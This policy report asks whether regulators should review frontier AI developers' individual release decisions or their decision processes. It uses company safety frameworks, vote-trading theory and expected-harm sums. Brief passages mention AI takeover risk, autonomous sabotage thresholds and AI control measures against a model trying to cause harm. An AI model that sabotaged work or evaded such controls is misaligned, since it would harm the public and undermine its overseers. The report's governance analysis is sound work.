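# Should regulators of frontier AI developers review individual safety decisions or the process that produces them?

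## Two ways to oversee a developer, and how a release is decided

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. For each model, they decide whether to release it and, if so, when, to whom and with what safeguards. Companies used to make this release decision on their own. Governments have begun to regulate it, and whoever designs the rules has to decide what the regulator should examine.

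Suppose a company plans to release a model on the first of March. Its safety staff want another six weeks to finish testing the safeguards, but the executives keep the March date. A regulator could review the decision itself by reading the test results and hearing from the safety staff, then allow the release, attach conditions or forbid it. Or it could leave the date to the company and examine how the company chose it. It would ask who ran the tests, whether the objection reached the people who decided, whether they answered it, and whether anyone wrote this down before the release, in what this report calls a decision record.

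A regulator using decision-by-decision review examines a particular safety decision and may approve, restrict or forbid it. In process review, the regulator examines how a company makes its safety decisions, without remaking each one.

Delays of this length do happen. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights (its learned settings) against theft and to improve its alignment (how well it follows users' intentions and keeps to human values). Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had triggered it. The public therefore knows the length of the delay and the company's reasons, but announcements tend to leave out whether some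 staff wanted three months or gave something up to get six weeks.

### Three separate choices

Arguments about whether to regulate "the decision or the process" tend to run three choices together.

A law's trigger is the fact that brings a company under it. This can be a feature of the company, such as its yearly revenue, or of a model, such as the computing power used to train it. The EU's AI Act uses features of the model. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the Act's special duties for providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A revenue trigger would miss a small company with a dangerous model, while a model trigger could cover a firm with very few staff to handle the paperwork. The trigger does not determine what the regulator does once a company is covered. A law that applies to large companies could still require permission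 for every release, and a law that applies to certain models could consist entirely of duties about how their makers manage risk.

A regulator can review a developer's individual decisions or the process that produces them. The two overlap in practice, because a regulator can hardly judge a process without reading the files on some actual decisions. But if the file on the March release turns out to be poor, a regulator reviewing the decision can stop the release, while one reviewing the process tells the company to improve how it makes decisions.

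The remaining choice is the standard that the regulator judges against. A substantive standard concerns how safe the result must be, and a procedural standard concerns how the company must go about deciding. It is natural to pair decisions with substantive standards and processes with procedural ones, but either object can go with either standard:

| What the regulator examines | Against a procedural standard | Against a substantive standard |
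|---|---|---|
| One release | Did the company finish its tests and answer the objections before it fixed the date? | Is this model, with these safeguards, safe enough to release? |
| The company's way of deciding | Can safety staff object, and do the people in charge have to respond? | Do decisions made this way keep the risk below the level that the law allows? |

### What the rules can require

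Rules also differ in what they specify and what they leave to the company. A prescriptive rule specifies the method the company must use. Schuett and colleagues' example is a requirement to follow a set protocol when evaluating models for dangerous capabilities. An inspector can check compliance by comparing the company's logs with the protocol.

A performance-based rule sets the required result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. For instance, a legislature might require that no release make individuals or small groups significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a standard for the whole industry in nearly those terms. This rule would be harder to enforce than a limit on chimney emissions, which an inspector can measure. Nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened, so the regulator would mostly be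 weighing arguments and test results.

Management-based regulation requires a company to plan for and manage its own risks, and to show that it does so. The AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is an example. This type of regulation suits process review, and it depends on a regulator who can tell whether a plan works or is only well written.

Schuett and colleagues address the further question of how specific a rule should be. They contrast detailed rules with broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Detailed rules give developers certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. Requirements can also fall between these extremes, and a single law can make some requirements more specific than others.

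Approval regulation, the strictest form of decision-by-decision review, bars a company from selling or releasing a product until the regulator has approved it. Under a milder form of review, the company may proceed unless the regulator steps in, so a slow or understaffed regulator does not delay the company.

### How Anthropic decides

Whichever form of review a government chooses, the company will already have its own procedure. Leading developers describe theirs in a safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its capabilities, test results and safeguards.

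*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In the planning stage, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk. In the evaluation stage, it compares its findings with those criteria and decides whether to accept the risk or reduce it. A release decision belongs mainly to evaluation, though it depends on the earlier stages.

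Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on a policy page updated on December 2.

First, the company's own specialists choose which threats to assess, test the model's capabilities and behaviour, and compare the results with four thresholds. Two of these concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with irreversible effects. The last covers automated research. Anthropic would treat it as crossed if its models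 could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress had doubled, plausibly because of automation.

Crossing a threshold has had different consequences since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Before then, the company was committed to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. It says that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic does promise to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead with a model past the automated-research threshold.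 In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. It also reserves the right to pause at other times. Outside those two situations, the policy has no rule of the form "past this line, no release" that a regulator could hold the company to.

Safeguards come next. At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to keep or improve a set of existing protections, including automatic filters on dangerous uses, access controls for trusted users exempt from the filters, and security for the model weights. It also pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. At the higher threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses.

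The specialists then draft a Risk Report, which sets out the evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the company's view of whether the benefits justify that risk. Colleagues review the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic will usually ask trusted outsiders to comment too. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what deployment or development may follow. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

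Once a decision is made, it goes to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, along with the report and the internal comments. Their explicit approval is required only when a "marginal risk" argument, that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose so much, plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. Otherwise the policy gives neither body a veto over a release, although the board keeps its ordinary authority over the company's executives.

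In the example of the March release, the safety staff recommend and two executives decide. The staff can argue for six more weeks in the comments, which the board and the Trust will eventually read, but the staff cannot block the date. Employees may also report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, but an executive who reads the staff's objection and overrides it has not broken any rule. At least one of the people who receive these reports must be an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

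Anthropic's reporting schedule complicates the review of a single release. The company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model. It must produce a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For internal deployment (use within the company), it must produce one within 30 days of finding that a model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. It can release a more modest upgrade with a system card and an older Risk Report. A regulator who asked for the safety documents on that upgrade might receive several, some written before the model existed.

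OpenAI divides the work in a similar way but gives its advisers a more formal role. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The group works from one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's thresholds are more binding than Anthropic's. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and at the "Critical" level it requires such safeguards during development too. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, because Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in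 many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework, so the 2025 text may no longer match its practice in every detail.

### What outsiders can see

The public sees Anthropic's policy before a release is decided, and the system card and Risk Report afterwards. Anthropic may redact parts of a Risk Report for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from spreading, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full text. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the internal comments, where a dispute over six weeks would appear.

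Outside reviewers see more, but only in certain cases. Anthropic commits to a full external review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for an outside reader to judge its conclusions properly. The Trust can also ask for a review, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers receive a nearly complete report at about the time the board does, after the executives have approved it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether the company followed its own steps. This check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it is a private version of process review against a procedural standard.

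Regulators may be working from different documents from those developers use to make decisions. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework covers released models and, for some risks, models used internally. Anthropic also handles legal requirements outside its scaling policy. A regulator who reads only the compliance document may miss part of the company's decision procedure.

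Since the autumn of 2026, a few outsiders have also been able to watch the middle of the procedure. Until recently, external testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists what such testing misses, including dangers that arise while a company is still using the model internally and those that depend on the company's controls. Apollo, itself a testing organisation, argues for evaluators who work inside the company with an employee's access.

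Anthropic has started to admit embedded evaluators. Under Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators can follow training, talk to staff and observe the decisions that govern how the company builds and deploys its models. When it announced the partnership, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and will publish its own risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with a pilot for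 METR, Apollo and two other organisations.

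## How bargaining inside a company ties safety decisions together

An evaluator who sits in on a developer's meetings may learn about bargains that the release file leaves out. Suppose the safety staff in the March example gave up their six extra weeks because the executives promised them more computing power for their research. The release date is then a bundled decision, meaning that the company settled it together with another matter and the terms of each depend on the other. A regulator will not learn from the test results why the company did not wait.

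One argument for process review comes from public choice, the economic study of how groups make decisions. If factions inside a company trade concessions, a release may have no rationale of its own, because some of the people who agreed to it thought it was a mistake and accepted it in exchange for something else. A regulator that reviews the release alone is looking for a shared reason that never existed, and if it changes the release, it upsets a bargain it cannot see. On this argument, the regulator should leave the bargain alone and check that the company decides under sound rules.

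### The company as a coalition

In 1963, Richard Cyert and James March broke with economists' practice of treating a firm as a single actor with a single goal. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes their starting point: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They described a firm as a coalition whose members want different things, never fully resolve their conflicts, and stay in return for side payments. These could be money, authority, personal treatment or company policy, and Cyert and March thought a significant number were policy commitments. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to build up strategy and organisations at the expense of finance and accounting.

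Promises like the dean's are hard to enforce. Game theorists often use a formula called the Shapley value to work out how a coalition could divide its gains. Gibbons points out that the formula assumes members can write contracts about decisions. Inside a firm, they often can't. A safety team can't sue the research division over next year's computing budget, so it has to rely on the executives to keep their promises and on its own continuing usefulness to them.

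Cyert and March also expected each part of an organisation to steer decisions by slanting the information it passes on, and expected colleagues to discount that information accordingly. An outside regulator reading the company's file would struggle to make the same adjustment.

Political scientists reached a similar view of governments. Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, observed that most analysts explain a state's actions by looking for the goal that would make them a reasonable choice. He added two other models. In one, government actions are the output of large organisations following their routines. In the other, they result from overlapping bargaining games among officials who differ in rank, aims and power.

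Allison illustrates the difference with a chess game that an observer can see only on a screen. The observer assumes that one player is moving the pieces according to a plan, but several players with different objectives might share control of them. Black's rook might then make a move that helps lose a black knight for no comparable gain, but leaves the rook as the main guardian of its corner of the board. An observer looking for the strategy behind that move would never find it. According to the public choice argument, a regulator reviewing a single release is in the same position.

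### Trading votes

Vote trading, or logrolling, is an exchange in which each party supports something it would otherwise oppose, in return for support on something it values more. *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), explains why people do it. A simple majority vote gives a passionate opponent and a lukewarm supporter equal weight. If the opponent can offer the supporter help on another question, both may gain. Trading changes the result only when the minority cares much more than the majority, since otherwise the minority won't offer enough to win anyone over.

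Their main example is a township of a hundred farmers. Each local road serves four or five farms, and a tax on everyone pays for repairs. If the farmers vote on one road at a time, every repair loses, because more than ninety farmers would pay for a road they don't use. If they can trade votes, each farmer promises to support the repair of other farmers' roads until he has a majority for his own, and the roads get repaired.

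The roads get repaired too much. Each farmer weighs the benefit of his own road against the cost of the repairs he has agreed to support, but he also pays for repairs that other farmers have arranged without him. The township ends up with better and more expensive roads than the farmers along them would consider worth the money. Buchanan and Tullock note that every farmer has behaved rationally and that anyone who refused to trade would have done worse.

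Buchanan and Tullock mention two ways to avoid this bargaining. The farmers could adopt a formula for when a road gets repaired, or they could let one person or a small group decide. Either can work for a series of similar questions, such as road repairs, but Buchanan and Tullock doubt that either could settle a series of very different ones. A safety framework with binding thresholds resembles their formula. If a company has committed to holding back any model that crosses a certain threshold, nobody in the company can offer the release of such a model as part of a deal. OpenAI's 2025 framework has commitments of roughly this kind, but Anthropic's current policy mostly does not.

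### A bargain over a release date

In the following invented example, each of three factions inside a company "votes" for a proposal by cooperating with it or against it by resisting it. No developer is known to poll its departments on release dates. A proposal goes ahead if two of the three factions cooperate. The numbers are how much each faction thinks it would gain or lose, compared with releasing the model after the full tests and leaving budgets as they are.

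| Proposal | Safety staff | Product | Research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early release | −3 | +5 | −1 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| A fifth of computing power for safety research | +5 | −1 | −3 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| Both together | +2 | +4 | −4 | Passes, 2 to 1 |

Two of the three factions think the early release is a bad idea, and two of the three think the same of the computing budget, yet the company does both. If a regulator asks the safety staff why the model came out in March, an honest answer would be that they agreed to the release in exchange for computing power.

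Now suppose that the regulator strikes out the early release. What happens next depends on whether the computing power has already changed hands.

| What happens | Safety staff | Product | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator leaves the bargain alone | +2 | +4 | −4 |
| It forbids the early release before the computing power changes hands | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It forbids the early release afterwards, and the safety staff keep the computing power | +5 | −1 | −3 |
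| The early release goes ahead, but the computing power never arrives | −3 | +5 | −1 |

If the regulator acts before the handover, the product team no longer has a reason to support the computing budget, and the bargain collapses. The company tests the model for six weeks, but it does less safety research, and the safety staff are worse off than if the regulator had stayed away. If the regulator acts after the handover, the safety staff get everything they wanted, and the product team gets nothing in return for its support.

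Product would learn from that. Suppose it has to deliver first and puts the chance of the regulator blocking the release at *p*. It expects +4 if the release goes through and −1 if it doesn't, for an average of 4 − 5*p*. That stays positive until *p* reaches 80%, so on these numbers an occasional intervention would not stop product from trading. But product would do better to insist that the release come first, since it then loses nothing if the regulator steps in. The safety staff would then have only a promise. If the company broke it, the result would be the last row of the table, where the safety staff get nothing in return for an early release that two of the three factions opposed.

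The bargain is fragile even without a regulator. Once the factions make it, the safety staff and research would both prefer to keep the computing budget and drop the early release (+5 instead of +2 for the safety staff, −3 instead of −4 for research). If they do, product and research would both prefer to cancel the computing budget too, which returns everyone to zero. The safety staff and product would then both gain by making the original bargain again. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, proved that the preferences that make vote trading possible are the same ones that produce such a cycle of majorities. Whatever the company chooses, a majority of its factions would prefer something else. To last, the bargain needs a chief executive who enforces it or a step that nobody can undo.

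### Bargains that leave everyone worse off

The package in the example adds up to +2 across the company, so a defender of vote trading could call it a success, though the research faction might disagree. Other trades leave every faction worse off. Suppose product wants to skip a round of testing, research wants its training runs exempted from security checks, and the safety staff want a month of extra paperwork for every minor update. Each proposal is worth +3 to its sponsor and −2 to each of the other two factions. If all three pass, every faction gets 3 − 2 − 2, or −1, which is worse than if none had passed.

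The factions can reach this outcome through a series of trades that each look sensible. Suppose every project comes up twice in a year. Product and research trade votes so that one project of each passes, and each gains 1 while the safety staff lose 4. Research then makes the same kind of trade with the safety staff, and later the safety staff make one with product. By the end of the year, each faction has gained 1 from each of two trades and lost 4 from the trade that left it out, for a total of −2, or −1 per round of the three projects. A faction that refused to trade would have lost 4 if the other two had still traded with each other. So each faction does better by trading, whatever the others do, but they all end up worse off than if nobody had traded.

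Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed that, in general, a trade helps the traders but can harm everyone outside it. They were trying to reconcile an old belief that vote trading is harmful with the newer view, shared by Buchanan and Tullock, that stressed its benefits. They concluded that occasional trading is probably good for the group, while systematic trading can leave every member worse off. Requiring wider agreement may not prevent this. Buchanan and Tullock expected the farmers to waste less if a repair needed more than a simple majority, but Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found a version of the paradox even when every decision needs unanimous consent.

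A regulator can therefore learn little about whether a company's bargaining is healthy from one release decision that was part of a trade. The damage comes from many trades adding up, which is easier to see across a year of decisions than in a single file.

### Majorities without a shared rationale

A group can also lack a coherent rationale even when its members haven't traded anything. Suppose three reviewers agree that a model should be released only if its testing is complete and its safeguards are strong enough.

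| | Is testing complete? | Are the safeguards strong enough? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's views are consistent, but the majority's views are not. The company's rule is to release a model if its testing is complete and its safeguards are strong enough. Most reviewers think the testing is complete, and most think the safeguards are strong enough, but most oppose the release. The company will therefore release the model if the reviewers vote on the two questions and it applies the rule to the results, but not if they vote on the release itself.

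Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2001) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem is general. No method of combining individual judgments can guarantee a consistent result if it must accept any mix of individual views, give every member equal weight and treat every question the same way. List and Pettit's (2004) follow-up, which has the same main title, compared this result with two older ones about combining preferences. Unlike the vote trading examples, which concern what each faction wants, the dilemma concerns what people believe to be true, so it can appear even in a company where everyone wants the same thing.

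This dilemma does not always arise. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that it disappears if the members can be seated in a row so that, on every question, all the yes answers are on one side and all the no answers on the other. Reviewers who differed only in how cautious they were could sit in such a row. The three in the table can't, because each is alone on one of the questions and would need a seat at an end, and a row has only two ends. So the dilemma is most likely when the reviewers are specialists who worry about different things, and a company would want specialists like these on a safety review.

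### When a company buys safety efficiently

Internal bargains may be good or bad for safety. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation, describes when they might be good. In his model, a developer gives up some of a system's usefulness to make it safer, but only up to a limit. Someone who wants more safety can either find techniques that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness.

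The model works well for what Shlegeris calls a rushed reasonable developer, one that shares your beliefs and values but is under pressure, perhaps because it thinks a rival a year behind would do great harm if it caught up. The model can also work for a developer that cares less about safety than you do, if people who share your views have leverage over it. His clearest example is a group of employees who can threaten to quit. The company will give up only so much in total, and the employees choose the concessions. Because they work there, they know what is worth asking for and can tell whether they got it, so they ask for whatever reduces risk most relative to what the company must give up.

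On this account, the safety staff who gave up six weeks of testing for a fifth of the computing power may have made a good deal for safety. They judged the research they could do with that computing power to be worth more than the testing, and they probably knew more about both than a regulator would.

Pressure from people with other beliefs or priorities works less well, because the company tries to satisfy those people. If it is responding to staff with poorly considered opinions, it will do whatever calms them with the least effort. Outside risk assessors have to persuade an audience, so both they and the company concentrate on what they can justify to it. A legislature has to choose its safety measures in advance, taking into account what inspectors can verify, and company lobbyists may change the text. Shlegeris thinks these situations may matter more than the simple bargains his model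 describes well.

He considers limiting the yearly risk that a company's AI takes over and letting the company choose how to stay below the limit, which would keep the trade efficient. He doesn't expect this to work, because he thinks companies will run risks on the order of 10% or 20% a year, high enough to seem insane to regulators, and that their risk assessments will obscure this. He therefore favours techniques that work even if the company is not very sincere, such as AI control, a set of measures meant to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. He thinks outsiders can check these more reliably than they can check whether a model is aligned.

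A regulator that blocks one release applies the kind of outside pressure he worries about, and it may force the company to swap a good safety investment for a worse one that is easier to see. But a regulator that inspects procedures also applies outside pressure, and a company can respond by spending its safety budget on improving its paperwork. His account gives a regulator reasons to be careful in either role and doesn't favour process review in particular. He also measures safety by the beliefs of whoever is bargaining for it, so if the staff are wrong about which risks matter, they will bargain efficiently for the wrong things.

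### Evidence from OpenAI

The "fifth of computing power" in the invented example comes from the best-documented bargain over safety at a frontier developer. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, the team never got close to that amount. OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter, and its leadership routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity between reviews.

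One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team what the promise meant. It could have been 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. In November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader and OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. Five of them said the shortages grew worse afterward, though another said the team had been short from the beginning.

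A *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026) quotes at length, gave further details in April 2026. Four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest machines. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". When he complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing and said the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed the company was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

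This episode closely fits Cyert and March's account. OpenAI made a commitment about policy, safety researchers stayed partly because of it, and they could not enforce it when their strongest ally lost his position. But no one has reported that they also dropped an objection to a release in return, so the episode shows a side payment without showing that a release decision was part of the bargain.

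An episode from 2019 is closer to bundling. While OpenAI was negotiating a large investment from Microsoft, Dario Amodei, who then worked there, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to keep a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any other developer that came close to building human-level AI safely before it did. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found that it gave Microsoft the power to block any merger. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Tech Brew gives the same outline, but it summarises the same investigation, which drew on notes by Amodei, who now runs a rival company. If the notes are right, OpenAI settled a safety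 rule as part of a financing deal whose terms then undid it.

Staff can also bargain by threatening to leave. The same investigation describes an early plan to raise money by making national governments compete to fund OpenAI. Executives dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. A former employee said Altman gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the danger of causing a war between great powers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says the idea was not serious.

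Other accounts describe safety decisions that involved no bargain. In *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, recalls that a draft of the company's first safety framework did not say whether it would release a model it knew to be at the "Critical" level of risk. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release models at the top two risk levels unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted one. He doesn't mention giving up anything in return, so they seem to have won by persuasion. The chief executive still kept the main say over whether a model was safe enough and could overrule the safety advisers.

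In another case, nobody seems to have weighed the matter. Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, and a researcher then at OpenAI told Farrow and Marantz that the review "was just kind of completely ignored". This release also lacked a safety rationale, in this case because people skipped the procedure.

In the spring of 2026 a federal court heard Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure, and witnesses testified under oath about some of the company's history. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee told the court Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and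 Musk said he would appeal. The trial concerned the company's purpose and who controlled it. This kind of testimony shows that people at the top weighed safety against money and power, but it doesn't connect a release date with a concession elsewhere.

There is fairly good evidence that developers bargain internally over safety, but only thin evidence that they trade away release dates. Nearly all of the evidence concerns one company, most of the events date from before 2025, and many of the witnesses are anonymous, left on bad terms or work for competitors. Outsiders may also never hear about some bargains, because people complain to reporters when a company breaks a promise but have little reason to when both sides keep their word. It is reasonable to believe that a release decision can be part of a larger bargain, but nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens.

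### What a regulator can still judge

Even if bundling is common, it does not easily follow that a regulator should leave individual releases alone, because bundling hides the reason for a decision but not necessarily its danger. If a model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon, it can do so whether the company released it early out of conviction or in exchange for computing power. A regulator that applies a substantive standard can test the model and its safeguards without asking why the company released it. The public choice argument is mainly an objection to a regulator judging whether the company had good reasons for a single release.

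Bargaining can still make the danger harder to judge if the regulator relies on the company's own documents. Safety staff who have traded away an objection have little reason to write it down in full, and they may be the specialists who know most about the risk. The regulator could reduce this problem by running its own tests or talking to staff directly. It could also require a decision record before anyone settles the date, though people can strike a deal before writing the record.

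The chief executive may also decide alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the final say to their leaders. One person can have a consistent set of reasons, so the voting cycle and the discursive dilemma need not arise. Gibbons notes that economists have mostly modelled firms as if the boss chooses and the choice takes effect. He thinks this assumption is too simple, and cites Chester Barnard's 1938 observation that good executives don't issue orders that people cannot or will not obey. March described the executive as a political broker.

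A developer's chief executive has to broker some deals, because the company's best researchers could find another job within days. Whoever brokers a deal knows what is in it. The executive in the example could tell a regulator, "We released early because product needed it, and we gave the safety team a fifth of our computing power to make up for it." The regulator can assess that rationale, which covers both decisions. If someone can explain the whole bargain, bundling does not imply that the release has no reason of its own.

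A regulator could review the whole package by requiring the company to disclose any commitments it made in return for agreement to a release, and allowing the release on condition that the company honours them. In the example, this would protect the safety staff against the worst row of the second table, where the company releases the model but never provides the computing power. It would give them the enforceable contract that a firm's members usually lack, which might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team.

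Package review has its own drawbacks. Many internal promises are vague or unspoken, as OpenAI's partly was, and some stretch over years, so it may be hard to say where a package ends. The regulator would have to look into budgets and appointments that have little to do with the model in question. A company that expected package review could also deliberately make something valuable depend on a risky release, then warn the regulator that blocking the release would mean losing both. Reviewing only procedures would not avoid bargaining, since a company's factions may have bargained over those too.

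The tables also have columns for the safety staff, product and research, but none for the people who would be harmed if the model helped someone make a weapon. Those people have no vote in the company and nothing to trade, much like the farmers outside the winning coalition, who pay for roads they voted against. A bargain worth +2 to the company's factions combined could harm the public by far more than that. The safety staff may speak up for outsiders, but in the example they accepted an early release they believed was a mistake.

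## The case for reviewing each major decision

Supporters of reviewing each major decision want a public body to represent people who are not party to the company's deals. They argue that a regulator needs to know how dangerous a model is with its safeguards in place, whatever the company's reasons for releasing it. They add that the harm may be irreversible, and that a company can decide carefully and still accept a risk that the public would refuse.

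### Costs that fall on outsiders

Suppose a release carries a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million. If the company can lose at most $5 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $5 million. It will therefore release the model for a gain of $50 million, because it expects to come out $45 million ahead. Everyone else can expect to lose $95 million, even after the company has paid out all it has.

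The same sums at other levels of risk show how far the company's interest departs from everyone's:

| Chance of disaster | Company's expected loss | Total expected harm | Does the company gain by releasing? | Is the gain larger than the total harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $1 million | $20 million | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1% | $5 million | $100 million | Yes | No |
| 0.5% | $25 million | $500 million | Yes | No |
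| 2% | $100 million | $2 billion | No | No |

The company gains by releasing until the chance of disaster reaches 1%. If it had to count everyone's losses, it would stop at 0.05%.

The company also has too little reason to test. Suppose six more weeks of testing would halve the 0.1% risk and cost the company $10 million in lost sales. Its own expected loss would fall by only $2.5 million, so it would rather not wait, even though waiting would reduce total expected harm by $50 million.

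These simplified sums assume that everyone knows the probability, that the disaster happens in full or not at all, and that the company cares only about money. They also treat a small chance of an enormous loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size. The $5 billion figure is too low for the richest developers. A company with $50 billion to lose would expect to lose $50 million in the example, which would cancel its gain, though in a larger disaster its loss would again be smaller than the total harm.

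The example also leaves out benefits to users, who often gain more from a product than they pay for it. If users of this model gained an extra $80 million, the total benefit would be $130 million against $100 million in expected harm, and blocking the release would be a mistake. The arithmetic is a reason not to leave the decision to the company alone, but it doesn't show that the regulator should block the release.

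If a government let companies release what they like and only made them pay for any damage, a bankrupt company couldn't pay, and no payment would bring back people who died in a pandemic. A developer also can't recall a model's weights once strangers have downloaded them. Mark and Scher observe in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that governments have usually adapted to new technology after a disaster. The United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and passed its main financial reforms after unemployment from the 2008 crisis had peaked. Mark and Scher think a similar delay could be fatal with an AI system more intelligent than people.

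### A careful process with a bad result

Suppose the company in the March example does everything a process reviewer could ask. The safety staff object, the executives answer them in writing, and both sides agree that the chance of disaster is 0.1%. The executives decide this is acceptable and release the model. A regulator applying a procedural standard would find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in the level of risk the company chose for itself.

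Competing developers could each make the "marginal risk" argument from Anthropic's policy, honestly and correctly, and all of them would release. A regulator with authority over all of them could hold them to the same limit, which no single company's process can do.

### How approval would work

Approval regulation, the strictest version of this position, combines required testing with a veto. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) stress in *An FDA for AI?* that the two strengthen each other. The regulator can insist on good tests because it needs the results for its decision, and the company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator probably sets a higher standard than the company does. A company with more products on the way also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

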